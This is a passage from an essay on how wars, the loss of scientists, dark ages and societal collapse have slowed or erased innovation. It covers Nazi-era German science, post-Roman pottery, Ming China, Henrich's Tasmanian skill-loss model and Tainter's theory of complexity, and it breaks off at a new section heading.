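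The damage also extended to technology. Iaria and colleagues searched 2.5 million US patents for words that scientists had first used in paper titles. "Magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar, appears 9,638 times. Scientists who had lost access to the other camp's best work introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents.

Deaths and bombs don't explain these losses. Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers than others. The war also caused few civilian deaths in Britain, Germany or the United States, and the results hold without the chemists, many of whom were making weapons. This is strong evidence that a breakdown in scientific exchange alone can slow science. The 30 per cent figure doesn't measure the war's total harm to science, because a comparison between fields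 leaves out any harm that affected all of them equally.

A modern war would interrupt access to journals less, since most papers are online. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty today is picking out the best of the millions of papers published each year. If so, scientists in hostile countries could still lose contact with the colleagues abroad who would have told them what to read, even if they could download every paper.

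### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Good scientists tend to work in good laboratories, so it is hard to tell which produces the results. Two events in German history help separate their effects. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and some departments lost many while others lost none. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and left others intact.

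Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average). This was four times the fall of 0.05 standard deviations caused by losing 10 per cent of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run.

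Universities found it harder to replace lost scientists than to rebuild laboratories, and other studies by Waldinger help to explain why. Departments that had lost scientists later hired weaker ones, and the doctoral students of dismissed professors had less successful careers. Good scientists attract and train others, so each dismissal also affected people who had never met the dismissed scientist.

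Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, conclude that the loss of people is again the main reason Ukraine's research output has fallen since the war began, even though shelling has damaged universities and power cuts have interrupted experiments. They recommend spending reconstruction money to help scientists stay in research and return home.

But the German results may understate the harm bombing would do now. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, say that generic research equipment, such as ordinary laboratory fittings, is easy to replace. Particle accelerators and factories for the most advanced computer chips aren't generic. If a war destroyed one of the few such chip factories, a country might need years to build another, even if all its engineers survived.

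### Knowledge that moved

Many of the scientists Germany dismissed continued their work abroad. Emigration hurts the country a scientist leaves, but the loss to the world's knowledge can be smaller.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, measured the gain to the United States by comparing patenting by US inventors in the research fields of émigré chemists with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Moser and colleagues (2013), in a draft of the paper, counted only 26 émigré professors and lecturers, whose patents fell into 60 of the 166 fields in the data.

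The émigrés might have entered fields that were about to flourish anyway. So Moser and colleagues also predicted the émigrés' fields from the work that dismissed chemists had done before 1933, when nobody could have chosen a field with exile in America in mind. This raised the estimated gain from 31 to 71 per cent. They suggest it rose because prejudice had kept the émigrés out of some of the best fields. For example, the chemical company Du Pont turned down the pioneering biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. But the estimates shrink after allowing for trends already under way in each field before 1933, so even 31 per cent could be too high.

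Most of the gain came from American inventors who were new to these fields, the majority of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Inventors already working in them didn't become more productive. People who had worked with the émigrés kept patenting at a higher rate into the 1950s, and so did those people's other collaborators. An émigré could therefore start a line of research that outlasted his career.

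Waldinger measured Germany's loss in research output, while Moser and colleagues measured America's gain in patents, so the two results can't be combined to find the net effect on the world. But the draft does show how much expertise survived. Germany and Austria dismissed 93 chemistry professors and lecturers, 17 per cent of the total. About nine in ten of them found professional work abroad, with 26 in the United States, 26 in Britain and the rest spread from Turkey to Latin America.

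Professors had an unusually good chance of escaping the Nazis because foreign universities and relief organisations looked for places for them. After the war began, barely a tenth of the Jews on American waiting lists could meet the conditions for a visa. When the Nazis murdered a young chemist or a skilled instrument maker who had found no refuge, any knowledge that person had not yet taught or written down was lost.

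Moving knowledge also requires a place that can receive it. In Mokyr's account of Europe, an inventor could escape to a rival state, and the scientists who fled in the 1930s could continue their work because Britain and the United States still had functioning universities. A war that closed the laboratories of every leading country at once would leave no such refuge, and much of the knowledge that would otherwise have moved would be lost.

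### Research for a war

War can also speed up innovation. Huebner noticed fewer innovations worldwide during both world wars, but the Second World War is famous for radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a US government agency, contracted out much of the American work. The Manhattan Project to build the bomb began there as one of dozens of programmes.

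*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on all the inventions funded by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development in World War II to trace how its contracts affected the places where the work was done. The contracts, among the largest public investments in applied research in US history, created technology clusters across the country, where high-tech employment and the founding of high-tech firms also rose. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, decades after the agency closed, apparently because firms and researchers benefit from being near others in the same field.

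This is good evidence that a large burst of research money can have lasting results. It is weaker evidence about war itself, because the fighting itself did not improve radar and a peacetime government could have placed the same contracts. The war mattered because it made voters and officials willing to pay for research on a scale that peacetime governments rarely fund. War also affects what the money is spent on. In the First World War, Fritz Haber's group in Germany put future Nobel laureates such as Otto Hahn and James Franck to work on poison gas, and nobody knows what they would have discovered otherwise.

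The United States was also in an unusual position. Bombers could not reach its universities, its courts and tax offices kept working, and it was receiving scientists its enemy had driven out. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, think that parts of the agency's approach remain useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising from that war to other settings.

Evidence from one country that stayed intact can't show whether wartime research succeeds only in intact states. Bombing alone doesn't seem to prevent success. Britain built code-breaking computers and Germany built jet fighters and long-range rockets while their cities were being bombed. Both still had a government that could choose projects, pay people and deliver materials. A state without such a government can't place research contracts. I therefore expect the gains to depend more on a working administration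 than on undamaged cities, and to be largely absent from civil wars, where two sides fight over the administration.

### Olson's case against long stability

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long periods of peace and unchanged borders slowly damage an economy. In his account, interest groups are hard to organise because people can benefit without contributing. Every member of a trade gains from a higher tariff, for example, so each would prefer that others do the campaigning. Groups overcome this problem only with time, good leadership and some luck. But once a union, cartel or professional association exists, it rarely dissolves, so a stable society accumulates them.

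Most of these groups are small compared with the whole economy, so they have little reason to care about its growth. Suppose a group's members receive 1 per cent of national income. If they win a rule that brings them $1 million, they bear only 1 per cent of what it costs the country, so they gain unless that cost exceeds $100 million. A group whose members receive half of national income would lose from the same rule once it cost the country more than $2 million. Olson thought this explained why countries with a few broad unions and employers' associations, such as Sweden, had done better than his general argument suggested.

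Such groups slow innovation partly by resisting new techniques, as the guilds did. They also slow it unintentionally, because a cartel or union has to bargain among its own members before it can respond to anything new. An economy full of such organisations therefore adapts slowly.

Olson's most famous evidence is that West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain after 1945. Dictatorship, defeat and foreign occupation had destroyed many of their old organisations, while Britain's unions and associations had survived. A simpler explanation also fits these cases. Countries that have lost buildings and machines but kept most of their skilled people can grow fast just by replacing what they lost, and Waldinger found the same kind of recovery in bombed university departments. West Germany and Japan were also further behind the United States than Britain was, so they had more of its technology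 left to copy.

Alesina and colleagues found that democracies and dictatorships grew at similar rates. This is evidence against the cruder claim that free elections harm growth by giving pressure groups more influence. It doesn't test Olson's claim, which is about how long a society has been stable.

Their result that instability slows growth does not contradict him either. They looked at the years when a government is likely to fall, whereas he was interested in what builds up over several decades without upheaval. In his best examples, growth came after the upheaval, when new governments had issued new money and enforced new laws. Russia in the 1990s had the upheaval without the settled rules, and its output fell by around 40 per cent. Destroying old interest groups may make room for innovation, but the newcomers then need protection.

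### Change that weakens its own foundations

Olson feared too little change, but the opposite worry is that change can be so fast that it destroys the conditions it depends on. The debate usually starts from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which divides people into those who favour "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, and those who favour "stasis", a regulated, controlled world. Postrel sides with dynamism, but she still wants a framework of rules that lets people make commitments that others can understand, rely on for a long time and enforce, and build more specific, competing sets of rules inside it.

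Critics of "naive dynamism" accept most of this but think it overlooks the time people need to learn how far they can rely on a commitment, and the time courts need to decide what it means. If technology keeps changing what people can do to one another, rules go out of date before anyone has learned to trust them. Innovation would then undermine the predictable conditions that made it possible. Alvin Toffler made a related argument in *Future Shock* (1970), warning that societies would become disoriented and unstable if they didn't manage the pace of change.

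Game theory makes the point more exact. Suppose two firms can each share their research honestly or cheat. If both share, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other nothing. In a single meeting, each firm does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop sharing for good once the other cheats. Sharing then pays as long as the chance w that the same game continues is at least

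(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With slow change, w might be 0.95 and the firms can trust each other. If new technology will probably transform the business before they next meet, w drops below 0.5 and the firms stop sharing honestly, even though they are no greedier than before. The example assumes that the firms know the payoffs, but often they don't, and then they can't work out whether cooperation is worth trying.

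The critics distinguish improvements along a familiar line, such as more housing, cheaper energy or better logistics, from technologies that change many parts of life at once. Shipping containers made trade much cheaper, and people could largely foresee what cheaper trade would do. Cars replaced horses, but they also let young couples get away from watchful neighbours, which helped to change sexual customs. The critics therefore think societies should build the first kind freely, rather than aim for a moderate speed in everything, and reserve great caution for a few of the second, above all nuclear and biological weapons and machines cleverer than people. Societies should build those few only after a collective decision.

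The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Hardly anyone in 1900 would have foreseen that the car would disrupt courtship, and anyone who did would probably have exaggerated the danger. Incumbents could also use the argument against new competitors, since each one makes the future less predictable for them. Rich countries also adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers within a single century and kept their courts and patent offices, so institutions can evidently keep up with a good deal of change.

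The argument gets stronger as change speeds up, because legislatures don't speed up with it. If a law takes five years to pass and the technology it covers doubles in capability every ten years, the technology improves by about 40 per cent in the meantime. If it doubles every five months, as METR's measure of the tasks AI can complete did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it improves about 4,000-fold. A singularity would therefore test this dependence more severely than anything in the last two centuries. The damage would probably be uneven, because research that pays off within months could continue under rules that nobody expects to last, but a twenty-year investment in a new kind of power station could not.

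### The stability innovation needs

The evidence suggests that predictable rules matter more to innovation than physical safety or an unchanging distribution of power. German science recovered from wartime bombing but not from the 1933 law that made a professor's career depend on ancestry and politics. Physical safety matters mainly because people have to survive and governments have to function, and research can withstand a surprising amount of damage to buildings. An unchanging distribution of power, if anything, hinders innovation, though the evidence for this is weaker because it consists mostly of historical cases that have other explanations.

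Rules can be predictable even when nobody can predict who will win under them. A patent expires on a known date, a bankrupt firm passes to its creditors by a known procedure, and a government that loses an election leaves office. Under each rule, the current holder loses something on terms known in advance, so investors can plan for the loss and newcomers can rely on it happening.

Such rules need someone strong enough to enforce them against the powerful, and they may fail when the people they would hurt control the courts or the army. They also need to change when technology makes them obsolete, preferably with enough notice for people to adjust. How much notice a society can give depends on how fast its technology changes.

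## What was lost in past dark ages

Many of the scientists Germany dismissed after 1933 took their knowledge abroad, so the world kept much of it. Some earlier societies, by contrast, lost writing, wheel-made pottery or mortared walls for centuries. The singularity hypothesis assumes that knowledge accumulates, but in a dark age some of it disappears.

### How Greece lost writing

In the Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, several states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. Fires destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, the Hittite empire in Anatolia broke up, and attackers burned the Syrian port of Ugarit. Egypt survived but lost its territories in the Levant.

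Greek palace officials had used a script now called Linear B, with nearly ninety signs for syllables and extra symbols for goods such as wheat and chariots. The architect Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 and found that the language was an early form of Greek. The tablets list sheep, wool, rations and land, and nobody has found a letter or a poem among them. Few people seem to have known the script. Specialists can distinguish the handwriting of only a few dozen scribes at the palace of Pylos. After the palaces burned, nobody needed the lists, so the scribes had no reason to train successors. The Greeks then had no writing for about 400 years, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from what is now Lebanon.

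Scribes wrote Linear B on damp clay and didn't fire it, so most of the tablets we have survived by accident, baked in the fires that burned the palaces. It seems unlikely that later Greeks wrote on leather or wood that has since rotted, because the Greek alphabet owes nothing to Linear B, and archaeologists have found no clear sign of writing on Greek pottery or stone from most of the dark age. On Cyprus, a related script outlived the collapse, and people wrote Greek with it until about the third century BC.

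Greece also lost its palace architecture and wall paintings. The number of settlements fell, though archaeologists disagree about how much the population shrank. People still spoke Greek, farmed, used the potter's wheel and worshipped Zeus and Poseidon, whose names appear on the tablets. Ironworking spread, and around 950 BC people at Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, buried a wealthy couple in a building almost 50 metres long, with goods from the Near East.

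Lead pollution gives a wider view of the period because smelting silver ore releases lead into the air, and wind carries some of it to distant bogs and glaciers, which preserve it in dated layers. Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026), in *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, compared lead from 19 peat records with the chemical signatures of thousands of ore samples. Their mining index, the number of matches per peat sample, falls only slightly, from about 58 in the Bronze Age to 51 in the Iron Age. But they date the Bronze Age from 2200 to 800 BC, so the average could easily hide a slump after 1200 BC.

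Greenland's ice allows much finer dating. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) found that lead emissions began a sustained rise around 1000 BC, as the Phoenicians expanded into the western Mediterranean. While Greece had no writing, its neighbours could still write and trade, and Greece eventually relearned writing from them.

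### Pottery and building after Rome

Archaeologists know far more about the end of the western Roman Empire. By the late fifth century, Germanic kings ruled most of its territory. Bryan Ward-Perkins, a historian and archaeologist at Oxford, argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people's living standards collapsed. Much of his evidence is pottery, because it hardly decays and archaeologists can often tell where and when it was made.

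Under the Roman Empire, good pottery was common even in poor households. According to an extract from *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), a peasant in northern Italy might eat from tableware made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Another extract, *Monte Testaccio* (Ward-Perkins, 2005), describes a hill in Rome about 50 metres high made entirely of broken oil jars, an estimated 53 million of them, mostly from southern Spain. Rome was exceptional because the state supported its food supply, but that support can't explain the tableware in peasants' houses.

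The losses were worst in Britain. Ward-Perkins (2005), in *A Return to Prehistory?*, reports that potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and didn't use it again for almost 300 years. Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick for centuries. Masonry may have gone out of fashion along with other Roman ways of displaying wealth, but a change in taste is unlikely to explain the loss of the wheel, which let potters make thin-walled pots faster.

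After Roman rule ended, Britain's economy fell even below its level before the conquest of AD 43. Before the conquest, southern Britain had regional potteries, silver coins and coastal trading settlements, which it didn't reliably have again until about 700. Luxury crafts survived, and the ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century had superb gold jewellery made in Anglo-Saxon Britain. But his grave also held a wheel-made pottery bottle that was almost certainly a prized import, though it would have been unremarkable in a Roman peasant's house.

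Other regions lost less. In the seventh century, potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland still used the wheel, and North African workshops still exported tableware, though mostly to a few privileged places. In northern Italy, one standard cooking pot had replaced the jugs, plates, casseroles and mixing bowls of the Roman kitchen. Ward-Perkins knows of no area in the post-Roman West where the range of pottery matched that of Roman times.

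### Population and living standards

The historian Bret Devereaux reviews the evidence on population and living standards in ACOUP's *Rome* (2022). In much of the West, the number of rural sites archaeologists can find drops by half or more from the late third or fourth century onwards, and by three-quarters in one survey near Rome. These figures exaggerate the fall in population, because wooden houses with few pots are harder to find than tiled Roman ones. But the cities were shrinking too, and if their people had moved to the countryside, the number of rural sites should have risen.

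Estimates by the historian Bruce Frier suggest that the Danube provinces regained their population of AD 164 around 1100, Gaul, Germany and Iberia around 1200, and Italy around 1250. Greece took until about 1650 and Egypt until about 1850, even though the eastern provinces declined later and more slowly. The East had been more crowded to begin with, and the Islamic world's centres of population lay further east. A late recovery date is therefore a poor guide to how severe the collapse was.

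The date also depends on what one measures. Works in Progress uses the ability to grow and transport enough food for large cities, and by that measure Europe didn't surpass Rome until the early modern era, more than 1,000 years later.

Evidence about diet and health is mixed. Cattle averaged 115.5 centimetres in height before the Romans, 120 under them and 112 in the early Middle Ages. Devereaux thinks farmers had too little food to feed their animals well, though they would also have had less reason to breed large cattle once the towns stopped buying meat. Human bones are harder to interpret. A 2007 study by Willem Jongman found that thigh bones became much shorter in the fifth century. But in 2019, with more data, he and two colleagues found that people were shorter when the Roman population was large and taller after it fell, perhaps because disease spread less easily. Devereaux points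 out that rich Romans often cremated their dead, so the Roman skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor.

### Why the skills disappeared

Pottery skills could disappear even if the potters survived, because they could lose too many customers to make a living. Suppose a potter must sell 3,000 pots a year and each household buys ten, so he needs 300 households within reach. If unsafe roads or poverty leave him with 100, he has to go back to farming, and those 100 households must make their own pots. If he trains no apprentice, nobody nearby will know the craft a generation later.

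In a passage reproduced in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Danger of Specialization* (2021), Ward-Perkins explains why Britain fell below its Iron Age level. Cheap, high-quality Roman goods had put simpler local producers out of business. When the specialists failed, people couldn't go back to the older crafts because nobody practised them any more. Rebuilding the skills and the regional trade took centuries.

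Devereaux finds no sign that farmers lost any techniques, but he thinks they produced less per person. Farmers who can rely on a market grow whatever suits their land best and buy the rest. Without a market, they grow a little of everything in case one crop fails. A region can therefore become much poorer while its farmers know as much as before. Growth that depends on trade and peace carries this danger, and Mokyr considered such growth typical of the centuries before 1750.

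### What the lead in Greenland's ice measures

McConnell and colleagues melted 423 metres of Greenland ice and measured the lead in it about twelve times for each year of the Roman period. They could date the layers to within a year or two. Earlier researchers had relied on 18 samples for the whole period from 1100 BC to AD 800. A model of the winds indicated that most of the lead came from Europe.

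Lead emissions in the first two centuries of the Roman Empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic, when civil wars disrupted mining. They plunged after 165, when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire. The first major recovery came around 750, with new mining in France and England. McConnell and colleagues conclude that the plague ended two centuries of economic growth.

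The plunge in lead came three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne. Judging by shipwrecks, trade declined later. Wrecks carrying clay jars become less common from the second century on, but merchants were switching to wooden barrels, which rot. Stone cargoes survive, and the number of wrecks carrying them stayed near its first-century level until about 400. Silver mining therefore seems to have collapsed more than 200 years before bulk trade by sea did. The lead is good evidence about mining and the supply of new coins, but much weaker evidence about the whole economy.

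The plague may not be the only reason mining stayed low for so long. During the Republic, emissions repeatedly fell when war broke out in the mining regions and rose again afterwards, so mines could recover from a shock. Delile and colleagues describe a more gradual decline, in which the state lost control of large mining systems and nobody opened major new mines to replace them. Their index falls from about 122 in the early Roman period to 63 in the late one, but they divide the periods at 250, so they can't test whether the drop began in 165. The index doesn't pass its early Roman level until 1300–1500, although at one bog in central France it is higher in the early Middle Ages than under Rome.

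### The dispute over the term "dark age"

In the fourteenth century, the poet Petrarch described the centuries after the fall of Rome as an age of darkness. Many historians now reject the term, partly because it judges a whole civilisation and ignores how much survived. Latin, Roman law and the Church continued in the West. The eastern empire lasted until 1453. The number of shipwrecks in the eastern Mediterranean suggests trade there recovered in the sixth century, then declined more sharply after 650.

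Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) encouraged historians to study the period as a transformation rather than a fall. Garrick-Mason quotes Walter Goffart, who in 1980 called the end of the western empire "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Ward-Perkins wrote his book partly to argue against this view. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) calls this reaction a Counter-Reformation.

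The historian Chris Wickham takes a more balanced position. According to Reviews in History's *Framing the Early Middle Ages*, he argues that most aristocrats became poorer, while peasants did comparatively well because systematic taxation had weakened. History News Network adds that, in his account, peasants' choices and needs long shaped the economy of much of northern Europe. Wickham avoids value-laden words and, as Frum notes, writes of a "simplification" of material culture instead of impoverishment.

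Wickham and Ward-Perkins could both be right. A peasant who no longer paid taxes could keep more grain but still have nowhere to buy a decent jug. Devereaux doubts that peasants gained overall, because the population should have grown if they were eating better.

Defenders of the early Middle Ages also point to new farming technology. A commenter on the 2009 forum essay *Why safety is not safe* recalls an argument from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* that the period brought better ploughs, harnesses and horseshoes, and much wider use of water mills. The historian Lynn White made the classic case in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). The heavy plough turned over the wet clay soils of northern Europe, which the light Mediterranean plough only scratched. The horse collar let a horse pull with its shoulders, although later experiments suggest that White underestimated Roman harnesses.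 The Romans had water mills too, but by 1086 the Domesday Book listed around 6,000 in England.

This spread shows that a poor and divided society can adopt new technology, though much of it came after about 700 and so isn't evidence of progress in the two centuries before. A village could build and repair a plough or a simple mill with a smith and a carpenter, and could use it without distant customers, whereas mass-produced tableware needed hundreds of buyers and safe roads. After Rome, people tended to lose techniques that depended on large markets and to keep or improve those that a village could support.

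The term "dark age" fairly describes British pottery between 400 and 700, but it is a poor description of Europe as a whole until 1000 and doesn't fit sixth-century Constantinople at all.

### China's halt without a collapse

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) was probably the most technologically advanced society of its time. It had printed books, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated from tax records that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, roughly as much as Britain did in 1796. China had perhaps ten times as many people as Britain, so its output per head was far lower. Donald Wagner, a historian of Chinese metallurgy, objects that the tax records can't support so exact a figure. Production was clearly very large, but the actual amount is unknown.

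War interrupted this progress. In 1127, invaders from the north captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, which had been a major market for iron. They also carried off a large water-driven astronomical clock that the official Su Song had built there. The Song court, now in the south, tried to build another and failed, even though Su Song's illustrated description survived. The Mongols conquered the rest of China in the following century, and a great many people died. But Chinese cities, books and administration survived, and the Ming dynasty reunited the country in 1368.

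The best-known halt came in peacetime, under a strong government. Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men, and reached East Africa. The court then ended the voyages. China lost the ability to build and supply such fleets, and most of the official records of the voyages were probably lost too. Private merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, often illegally, but the Chinese navy's next operational mission off East Africa began only in 2008, against Somali pirates.

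Historians have proposed several reasons for the court's decision. The voyages were expensive and brought more prestige than profit. The Mongols remained a threat on the northern frontier and captured an emperor in 1449. A restored Grand Canal carried grain to Beijing, so the government depended less on ships at sea. Civil officials also disliked the voyages because their rivals, the palace eunuchs, ran them. These reasons are compatible, and any government might have made the same choice. But China had only one court, so no rival ruler could take over the project.

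It is harder to explain why Chinese technology as a whole lost its lead. Mark Elvin argued in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973) that population growth made labour cheap and materials expensive, so labour-saving machines didn't pay. If wages halve and the price of a machine doesn't change, a machine that would have paid for itself in five years takes ten. The economist Justin Yifu Lin suggested in 1995 that China led while inventions came from craftsmen's experience, because it had more craftsmen, and fell behind when Europeans turned to systematic experiments. Chinese civil service examinations rewarded knowledge of the classics instead. Other writers blame geography or the irrigation that rice requires, and according to *Why safety is not safe*, there is still no consensus.

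China's economy as a whole did not halt either. Farmers adopted maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, cotton weaving spread, and by 1850 the population had passed 400 million. Some industries shrank because officials restricted them. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* links a drop in East Asian lead pollution around 1375 to Ming limits on mining.

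### Henrich's model of skill loss

The sea cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used a few dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland used. They had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or fishing nets. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but gave up both several thousand years ago.

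Anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a population can lose skills just because it is too small. In his model, N learners in each generation all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is difficult, so the most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, and β measures how widely results vary. Occasionally a learner surpasses the person being copied, through luck or a good idea, and the next generation copies that learner instead.

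Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of N learners is then, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak of the curve, where ln is the natural logarithm. The peak for the next generation lies α below that best learner. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having an exceptional learner to copy. They cancel when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 9, this gives e^8.423, or about 4,550 people. The table shows what happens to the same skill in populations of other sizes.

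| Number of learners | Change in average skill per generation, in units of β |
|---|---|
| 100 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | −0.1 |
| 4,550 | 0 |
| 10,000 | +0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | +5.4 |

Simple skills survive in much smaller groups: about 83 learners are enough when α/β is 5. The threshold is very sensitive to this ratio. It is about 1,700 people when the ratio is 8 and about 12,400 when it is 10. Estimates of the Tasmanian population before colonisation range from about 3,000 to 8,000, so the model can predict either loss or progress, depending on a ratio that nobody has measured for any Tasmanian skill.

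Archaeologists have raised several other objections. Many of the missing tools, such as the boomerang, may never have existed in Tasmania, because some spread on the mainland only after the sea had risen. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to abandon others. Bone points were useful for making fur clothing in the Ice Age but less useful in a warmer climate. Seals and shellfish may have been better food sources than fish. Later Tasmanians also began to use bark or reed canoes to reach offshore islands, which is hard to explain if their skills were in general decline.

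Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Other studies of hunter-gatherers have found that environmental harshness predicts tool complexity better than population does. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complex designs. This supports Henrich's mechanism, but a laboratory game can't show that the same process caused the losses in Tasmania.

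### What failed, and whether it could fail today

The societies differ in what failed, as the table shows.

| | Greece after 1200 BC | Roman West | Ming China | Tasmania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Fell by a disputed amount | Fell sharply | Grew in the long run | Small throughout |
| Trade | Shrank | Bulk trade collapsed | Private trade continued | None with the mainland |
| Records | Writing disappeared | Writing survived, largely in the Church | Books were plentiful, but most records of the voyages are missing | No writing |
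| Specialists | Scribes lost their employers | Potters and masons lost their customers | Builders of the largest ships lost their work | Perhaps too few skilled people to copy |
| Official support | Palaces fell | Tax-funded demand dwindled | The court withdrew it | No central government |

The loss of Linear B is the weakest comparison with the present. The script had one main use, and only a small number of officials knew it. Billions of people can now read, and libraries on every inhabited continent hold printed copies of the same books. Almost any disaster that left people alive would leave some who could read those books.

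The Roman case carries over to the present much better, because printing doesn't preserve the demand for specialists' work. Ward-Perkins makes this comparison in a passage that Laudator Temporis Acti reproduces, noting that people today depend on hundreds of thousands of specialists around the world and couldn't meet their needs locally even in an emergency. If those specialists lost their markets, many of their skills might disappear even though their manuals would survive.

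Technical knowledge can be lost even in a rich and peaceful country. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Engineers needed years to make the material again. Even complete records would have left out one cause of the difficulty. According to the Los Alamos laboratory, the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had understood.

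Digital files are easy to copy, so a local fire or war is unlikely to destroy every copy. But they are more fragile than paper in a general collapse. A hard drive may fail within a decade, and reading it takes electricity and a working computer. People would have to keep making new copies, which would require some of the industry that the files describe.

Copies of written knowledge do not protect against what happened in Ming China, where printing flourished after the government stopped paying for its sea voyages. A government can end a project by cutting its funding, even if every book about it survives. Today several countries and many companies pay for research, so one government's decision matters less, but a shared crisis could lead all of them to cut back at once.

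If Henrich is right, books and videos lower α by making skills easier to copy. A connected population of eight billion is also far above any threshold in the table. But N is only the number of people learning a particular skill. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and only its staff and suppliers know how to build those machines. A disaster could end the skill by scattering those people, even if most of the world's population and all of its libraries survived.

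## Why complex societies collapse, and whether growth brings it on

Rome survived plagues, civil wars and invasions for centuries before its western half fell, so a single shock can't fully explain the fall. A theory of collapse has to explain why a society became more fragile. Scholars have blamed the resources needed to run a complex society, competition among its elites, and inequality. Others blame growth itself, and if they are right, a society on its way to a singularity would be bringing on its own collapse.

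### The rising cost of solving problems

Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, set out the first of these explanations in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) defines collapse as a rapid loss of an established level of social, political or economic complexity. A society is more complex when it has more specialised roles and institutions, and more rules to hold them together.

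Tainter thinks complexity makes more work for people, so they don't seek it for its own sake. The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert needed only two and a half days a week to get all their food, and spent the rest of their time at leisure. People accept more complexity when a problem forces them to. If raiders threaten the harvest, a chief may hire guards, then a tax collector to pay the guards, then an inspector to watch the tax collector. Most of these additions solve the problem they were meant to solve, so societies keep making them.

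But people choose the easiest solutions first, so later ones bring less for the same effort. Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. Milk per cow rose by 50 per cent, but milk per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent. That implies about 82 per cent more labour per cow, so each extra hour of work produced about 60 per cent as much milk as an hour had before.

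The table applies this reasoning to a whole society, using invented figures. Each layer of officials uses 10 units of output a year, and each brings a smaller benefit than the one before.

| Layers | Benefit of the last layer | Total benefit | Total cost | Surplus | Surplus after a shock costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 64 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
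| 4 | 10 | 74 | 40 | 34 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 81 | 50 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 86 | 60 | 26 | −4 |
| 7 | 3 | 89 | 70 | 19 | −11 |

A society with six layers can support itself in a normal year. If a war or a drought then takes 30 units a year, the society falls short by 4, and adding a seventh layer to respond raises the shortfall to 11. Cutting back to three layers would leave a surplus of 4, so the society now does better by simplifying than by trying to repair itself. But the cuts may be made by provinces that stop paying taxes, and they have no reason to stop at the best number of layers. Tainter (2014) argues in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* that a resilient society needs spare capacity for solving problems, and that diminishing returns use it up.

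The fifth layer costs 10 and brings 7, so a sensible government would never add it. Tainter argues that societies add such layers anyway because complexity builds up over decades or centuries, too slowly for people to see its effects easily.

A complex society can avoid collapse by simplifying or by finding new sources of energy. In Tainter's account, the Byzantine Empire survived the loss of its richest provinces in the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. Industrial societies kept adding complexity, using coal and oil to support it. In the example, if cheap energy cut the cost of a layer from 10 to 4, six layers would leave a surplus of 62, more than enough to survive the shock.

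### A test on patents

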